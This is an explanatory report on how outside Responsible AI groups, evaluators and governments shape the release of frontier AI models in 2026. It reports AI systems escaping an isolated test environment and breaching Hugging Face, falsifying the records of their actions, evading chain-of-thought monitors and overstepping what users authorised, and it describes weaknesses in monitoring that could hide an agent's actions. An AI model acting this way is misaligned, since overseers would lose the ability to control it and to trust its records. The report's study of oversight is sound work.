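# How Responsible AI communities influence the release of frontier AI systems, and how Washington, Brussels and Beijing shape that influence

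## Who the Responsible AI communities are and what it means to influence a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and within the law each company decides when a model is ready for release, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Many people outside the companies want a say in these decisions. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave a common reason in a September 2026 letter to governments and developers. He wrote that the world relies almost entirely on a small number of powerful companies to choose well for everybody, according to *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* in The Straits Times. *Civil Society* (Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, 2025) points out that governments, the obvious check on these companies, often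 depend on them for expertise and look to them for economic growth. It argues that organised citizens and researchers should act as a counterweight to both governments and companies.

### The communities

These outsiders are usually called the Responsible AI community, though there are several communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial to society. The communities that matter for release decisions are the people and bodies who do this work outside a developer's management.

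Rights and consumer groups represent people affected by AI systems. Access Now campaigns for digital rights, and BEUC is the European federation of consumer organisations. Both signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, a complaint about an EU advisory body on AI, as did the AI Accountability Lab, an academic group at Trinity College Dublin. Independent evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices from outside. Apollo Research in London, for instance, looks for signs that a model is pursuing goals it hides from its users. How much evaluators are allowed to see varies widely. Auditors check a system or a company against a written rule. The American firm BABL AI, for example, checks hiring software for bias under a New York City law. Standards professionals write rules that auditors can check against. Their main international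 committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, produced a standard for managing AI within organisations in 2023, and many experts from industry took part.

Companies also employ people to make their models safe and fair, often people with the same training. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains why the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff like this can see a model long before outsiders do, and they can argue against a launch directly to the people deciding it. But they answer to management, which can overrule them. The two groups overlap. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as affiliations on the paper about responsible AI.

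### Present harms and severe risks

Outsiders disagree about which dangers should come first. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes the "AI-Ethics community", which works mainly on immediate harms, from the "AI-Safety community", which works on threats to humanity as a whole. A typical concern for the ethics community is software that wrongly denies people a benefit or a job, while the safety community typically worries about a model that deceives the people in charge of it.

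The safety and ethics strands have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety strand to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, then turned such fears into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. The ethics strand grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose objective it was and which existing inequality the system has reproduced at scale.

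Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers' talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Safety researchers, and engineers generally, complain in turn that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give them nothing definite to build.

Two studies have measured the split between the strands. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one strand. That figure is uncertain because the sorting relied on keywords, and 51% of the authors who had written at least two of the papers counted as "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of 3,555 papers did not engage in substance with the other strand. But a paper on making a classifier robust to noise counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss bias in welfare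 software. A language model did the first round of sorting, and its scores matched the researchers' own only moderately until the researchers reviewed the disagreements. Open hostility was rare, with 32 papers rejecting the other strand's framing outright, most of them from the ethics side.

The quarrel was much more visible in politics. In 2023 experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about frontier models. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations complained to the prime minister that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, as Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and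 a “missed opportunity”* (2023) records. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions that joined the letter, quotes the letter's objection to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems.

A few civil-society groups did get invitations, and on 1 November some of them issued a joint statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. Seven organisations and five individuals signed. They did not deny that frontier models might do great damage, but they asked governments to regulate the full range of risks and to begin by enforcing existing laws. They argued that a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security lapses was enough to act on, and that a society without the institutions to handle today's harms would be unprepared for future ones.

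One of the signatories was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the communique did not come only from the ethics strand. The dispute was about which work should come first and who got to decide. The signatories objected that the summit had admitted only a small subset of civil society and had treated a narrow section of industry as the leading experts. On releases, they agreed with many safety researchers that the law should require independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, on terms that companies do not set.

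By 2026 the strands were signing the same documents. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on the most severe risks. On 29 September 2026 a rights coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Their statement, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), cites mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs together with experts' warnings of an existential threat. Türk also raised both kinds of concern that month. He said that AI harms "are already occurring", as The Tribune's *At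 a watershed moment for AI* reports, and warned about AI agents that get around their safeguards.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, so their figures cannot reflect this change. But signing a joint declaration is much easier than agreeing on what a company should test for.

### What there is to influence

The word "release" suggests a single moment, but a company faces a series of choices about each model, and outsiders may want to influence any of them. It can:

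- use the model only inside the company;
- give it to selected outside users;
- release it to everyone, through an app or a paid connection for software developers;
- publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after which anyone can run a copy and the company cannot call it back;
- restrict a model that is already out, by narrowing who may use it or what it will do;
- withdraw it.

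These are all deployment decisions, and they don't always come in that order. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners and put off the full launch, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The same month, Anthropic switched off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users after a US export-control order. Two weeks later, the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations.

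Internal use is the easiest of these decisions to overlook, since no customer sees the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public. The paper gives several reasons why a model might be more dangerous during this period than afterwards. Staff may work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, including some trained to comply with every request. The model may have access to computing power, the company's own code and perhaps even the training of its successor. The company also has weaker commercial reasons to make the model safe, because there are no paying users to complain about it.

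Much of this was conjecture in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because companies published so little about internal use. An incident in July 2026 made it more concrete. Two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, as CBS News recounts. OpenAI later said that the pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype "never intended for public release" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was testing this model rather than putting it to everyday use, but the breach still harmed an outside company. Anyone whose influence began only at launch could not have affected how OpenAI handled this model, because it was never going to be launched.

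### Four levels of influence

Outsiders' role in a release can be divided into four levels: being informed, being consulted, being owed an answer, and being able to block it. Older industries have working versions of each.

Informed outsiders learn about a decision and perhaps the reasons for it, usually too late to change it. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports, which patients' groups can then read. The nearest equivalent in AI is the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Outsiders are not guaranteed even this much information. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than two dozen organisations had to ask the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security.

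Outsiders who are consulted give their view before a decision, but the decision-maker can ignore it. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None of them voted that the main trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked, but the agency approved it the following June.

The third level, owed an answer, adds a duty to reply. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States and makes recommendations, but it cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law gives the Secretary 90 days to respond in writing, with reasons for any refusal. The Secretary can still refuse, but the refusal is on the record and others can judge the reasons.

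Some outsiders have the power to block an activity. For example, with narrow exceptions, a company may not test a new drug on people in the United States until an institutional review board has approved the trial. The board can reject the trial, and at least one of its members must have no other tie to the institution.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of these decisions belong to a public agency that already has legal duties to explain itself, whereas a company usually decides whether to release a frontier model. The US government did force a frontier model from Anthropic off the market in June 2026, but no rights group or evaluator had comparable power over the company.

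### Why influence is hard to prove

When a company holds back a model after a group warns about it, it is hard to tell whether the warning influenced the decision. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what users had authorised. That finding came from inside the company, but CBS News also describes what else was happening: a run of embarrassing incidents with AI agents, a public warning from a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, a call to slow down by Anthropic's chief executive, which OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed, and a meeting with the president the next day. Others, including the president, were pushing the opposite way. Any or none of these pressures might have influenced the decision, and OpenAI had no obligation to say.

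The coalition's call for a moratorium can't have caused the decision, because it came a day later, on 29 September. Türk's letter came two weeks before the decision and could have influenced it, but nothing in OpenAI's stated reason suggests that it did.

A convincing case of influence needs a dated finding or demand from outside the company, a later change in what the company does with the model, and a source that attributes the change to that finding or demand. The source might be the company, someone who took part in the decision, or a document written at the time. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 clearly meets all three requirements, since the company said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, but it shows influence by the government rather than by the Responsible AI communities.

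Attributions need checking as well. A company may thank outside experts because it looks good, or name the government because customers are annoyed about a delay, and a campaign group has its own reasons to claim a victory. An attribution is more credible if the change matches the specific fault that outsiders reported than if it follows a general expression of concern. This standard will also miss some real influence. A developer that expects an outside test may fix a fault before the evaluators arrive, and then there is no outside finding to put a date on and nothing for the company to attribute.

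## How a company decides to release a frontier model

When a company finishes training a frontier model, its own staff don't yet know everything the model can do, so they test it before launch. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for how the test results should affect the release decision. It sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what must be in place before the company proceeds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

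### Tests and thresholds

The dangers that most often appear in these frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company defines a threshold for each danger, and staff judge from their tests whether the model has crossed it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole laboratory process by itself once someone connects it to the equipment. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

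Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a way the company's staff have foreseen. It also sets an alert that triggers before a model reaches such a level. In March 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had triggered the alert for cyberattacks. It thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

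Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped naming in advance the tests that a model must pass, because such tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its staff now have to argue from whatever evidence they have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Without a published pass mark, it is also harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken its own rule. The thresholds can also change, as they did when Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026.

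Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object that these risks fall on everyone while private companies decide what is "safe enough". Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors". The Berkeley researchers go further and propose that governments, academics and civil society help choose the thresholds. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. One practical difficulty is that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

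### Safeguards, sign-off and the system card

If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's current protections against weapons misuse include classifiers (smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

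At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, then reviews the case. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says this advice goes to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". Since the Hugging Face breach, the company has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

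At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the decision. They approve the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models, and decide on any release that depends on it. The board hears of the decision afterwards. Most launches fall between reports, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

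Outsiders can take part in this process before launch, but mostly only if the company wants them to. Anthropic's reports cover evaluations by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework provides for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible". Under such wording, a company can skip outside tests for a particular model without breaking a promise.

Anthropic has gone further with its Risk Reports, at least on paper. It says it will work towards having outside experts read a nearly complete version of each report and publish their criticism. It is obliged to arrange this review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees described below, requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire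 research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is speeding up progress to about twice the earlier rate.

The reviewers also get the report late, after the executives have approved it. It reaches them within a week of reaching the board, and they have 30 days to comment, though Anthropic hopes to move their review earlier. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. On the scale of influence, they are well informed and can warn the public, but the policy does not require Anthropic to answer them.

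Everyone else usually learns about the tests from the system card, which is published with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, candidly reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought. The company's monitors read this written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI's testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that without such instructions Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model. Outside researchers could not dispute that judgement until launch day. A card can also change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the model.

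### What Anthropic removed from its pause pledge

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect that day, dropped that wording.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in a later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the pledge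 was absolute.

Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait if a careless competitor is close behind.

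Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and the new Risk Reports cover some models that only its staff use. But Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps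 regulators, whereas a report in which the company says the risk is high and justifies going ahead will probably attract less attention. This hurts outside groups, because a company's own promise is one of the few things they can hold it to.

In April, Anthropic (2026) edited two passages of the new text after outside readers told the company they were unclear. It defined its threshold for AI research more precisely and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company attributes both edits to those readers, so their influence is unusually well documented. The influence was also minor, since Anthropic considered neither edit a significant change and no model's release depended on them.

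### Directors and trustees

A few people oversee a company's executives without working for them. At OpenAI, they sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI reorganised it in 2024, the other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

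The committee can halt a release it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said its remit ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health, so it covers the concerns of both the safety and the ethics communities. OpenAI has also made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Decoder described the committee's power as one to delay a release "along with the full board", which leaves unclear whether its four directors could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. Either way, they depend heavily on management, which briefs them on the safety evaluations of major models.

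Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. The Trust's most direct power over releases is its approval of certain Risk Reports. Anthropic may admit that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, but argue for going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. For an ordinary report, the executives' approval is enough, and the Trust only receives the report and their decision.

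Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. The Trust can therefore bring in independent critics even if management objects. Anthropic must also consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself, though the board has the final vote.

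Kolter and the trustees are outside management, and Kolter works mainly as a university academic. Their powers still come from the company's own legal arrangements, and they do not represent any outside group. A rights organisation that wanted to stop a launch could try to persuade them, but it has no right to a hearing.

### Four decisions in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of cybersecurity risks. In an opinion piece, Hatheway treats this as a choice by the company's executives and mentions no outside body that asked for it. She worries that a different chief executive might have chosen otherwise. Her piece can't rule out that someone outside advised Anthropic, but it doesn't include the dated outside finding needed to support a claim of influence.

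In June 2026, a US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Fable 5 stayed off for about 18 days. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, and the government's first concession applied only to American organisations, which suggests it was worried about who could get hold of the models. No evaluator or campaign group is credited with bringing about the order.

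OpenAI's own tests led to the limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on internal evaluations from the preceding days and on "expert assessments", but does not name the experts, who could be employees. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

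Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the early evidence on Astra and the breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped deployment-focused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and started rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Hugging Face thus had a large effect on OpenAI's plans because it was the victim of an accident, not because OpenAI took its advice as a critic.

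OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. By then it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high risk. It says that part of what it knows about the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) came from internal and external testing, and that it fixed problems the testing found. Outside testers therefore probably helped to shape the safeguards, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a say in whether or when to launch.

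OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found that the model could overstep what users had authorised. Shortly before that decision, on 20 September, a different model that was still in training had exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. In November the company cited GPT-6.1 as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards, which is consistent with the explanation it gave in September. Both times, OpenAI presented the decision as an application of its own standard and did not credit an outside finding.

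OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the available accounts of these decisions, and a company has some reason to present caution as its own idea. Even so, only one of the decisions has an undisputed outside cause, and in that case the outsider could compel the company to act.

### Who can say no?

A framework can be detailed and public and still leave every decision with the people who want to launch. To check for this, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking who outside the organisation checks a decision and what those people can do when they disagree. It also puts two other questions to each developer. The first is who inside can stop a system and who answers for approving it. The second is what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

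Rosenbacke and colleagues accept only answers that someone else could verify. An answer must include a named person, a date and a number, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company must also describe a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. By this standard, OpenAI has part of an answer to the question about insiders, because its committee's chair is a named person with authority to halt a release. Describing that authority is not enough, because Rosenbacke and colleagues count an unused and untested stop as "a claim, not a fact".

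The paper says that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop a release. Three of the four decisions fit this description. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI launched Astra and shelved GPT-6.1, and no outside group could overrule either company. External testers of Astra could report a jailbreak, but OpenAI could still approve the launch even if the testers thought its fixes were inadequate. Fable 5 is the exception because the government could say no and did. That power came from export law, and Anthropic's own rules do not include it as a check on the company's releases.

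A decision to halt work can also be wrong, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want any outside supervisor to follow rules on what evidence justifies a halt, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. Under their proposal, the supervisor could halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a fund to finance the supervisor, so that no company could cut off a critic's funding. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit to their offices would have access but could not halt anything.

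The plan has weaknesses that its proposers mostly concede. It would start as a contract, and a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, so they expect a law would have to follow. The supervisor would depend on the laboratory for information, and many of its staff would have worked for one. It might also not use its formal powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The argument for the plan relies largely on analogies with banking, aviation and medicine, and the paper reports no trial of such a supervisor in AI. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a stake in the plan.

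Their immediate request is much smaller. They want each laboratory to publish a map of who holds each power over its models, who can override that holder, and who is told when that happens. This would require no contract or law and would reveal nothing about a model's capabilities. OpenAI's map could make clear whether its safety committee needs the rest of the board's agreement to delay a launch. It might also state who is allowed to give the instruction to stop at the company's new "control room", which can then cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

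## Outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies

Outsiders can test a frontier model for dangers before launch if the company lets them. In a third-party evaluation, an organization that the developer does not own or run tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, has done this work since 2023. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments, 19 in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR did not need permission.

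### Testing a model from outside

Most evaluators work through an API, a connection for sending a model tasks and receiving its answers. The company chooses whether they test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, or the candidate for launch. OpenAI supplied both for its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may behave differently by launch. Testing the launch candidate reduces that risk but may leave little time to change the model. Some evaluators also get a version without the usual refusals, which shows what a user could do after getting past the safeguards.

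The time allowed for testing has varied widely. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, but that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving testers of new models only days. OpenAI replied that automated tools and tests on near-final models kept safety a priority. A hurried test can still prove that a danger exists, but if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

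METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Donors fund it, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that other customers pay for, and it uses both in its research as well as its evaluations. A company might not invite METR back after an unwelcome report.

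Evaluators usually write their own reports, but the company has a say in what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

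Outside evaluators can learn a good deal about a model through an API alone. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked outside laboratories to apply their own methods to questions about deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes similar work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

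But an API gives evaluators almost no view of how the company uses the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI, gives an example. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators could not have found that gap by querying the model from outside.

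A company could build a replica of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to check that it matched the original, which changes constantly. Remote access to sensitive material is also a security risk because someone who steals an evaluator's login may get the same access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

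### The first evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get nearly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in the company's offices. Regulators have long inspected banks, nuclear plants and drug factories on site. Charnock and colleagues identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems.

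One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some kinds of agent activity escaped monitoring altogether, and the monitors were easier to fool than they should have been. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped. However, the tester examined only some of the monitoring, and METR's account does not mention checking whether staff acted on the monitors' alarms.

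In the second case, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI in July and August to investigate what the agents had done in the Hugging Face breach and why. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, then made two more invitations, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

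The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was far more than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in API credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the output of these agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team also estimated that the records were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation, and found signs in roughly 7% of the transcripts that those agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

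At the same time, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood carried out a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their work devices on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

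OpenAI received 61 pages of findings. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose on their own anything OpenAI removed. Readers therefore could not tell whether an omission was trivial or changed the overall meaning.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He thought that AI's growing ability to build its own successors was now driving progress. He also committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and named METR as a suitable candidate. Without such evaluators, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had slowed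 down, because they can't see how fast its unreleased models are improving.

The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Neither Amodei's nor Altman's pledge settled what evaluators would see or who would control their reports.

Six days later more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophic risks, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI. All signed in a personal capacity. They wanted companies to meet five conditions:

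- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction should be quick and should protect only critical interests such as security, privacy, trade secrets and public safety.
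- Evaluators should have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if they report something unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can stay off limits.

The companies did not accept all of these demands. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information about how a model works can be commercially valuable and also essential to judging how dangerous the model is. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* recounts that a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible as they went on.

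### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that they can publish without its approval. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

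METR is the only organisation with these rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, so Anthropic can still block publication of an outside review of one of the gravest dangers in its own framework. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, but they see less than METR does.

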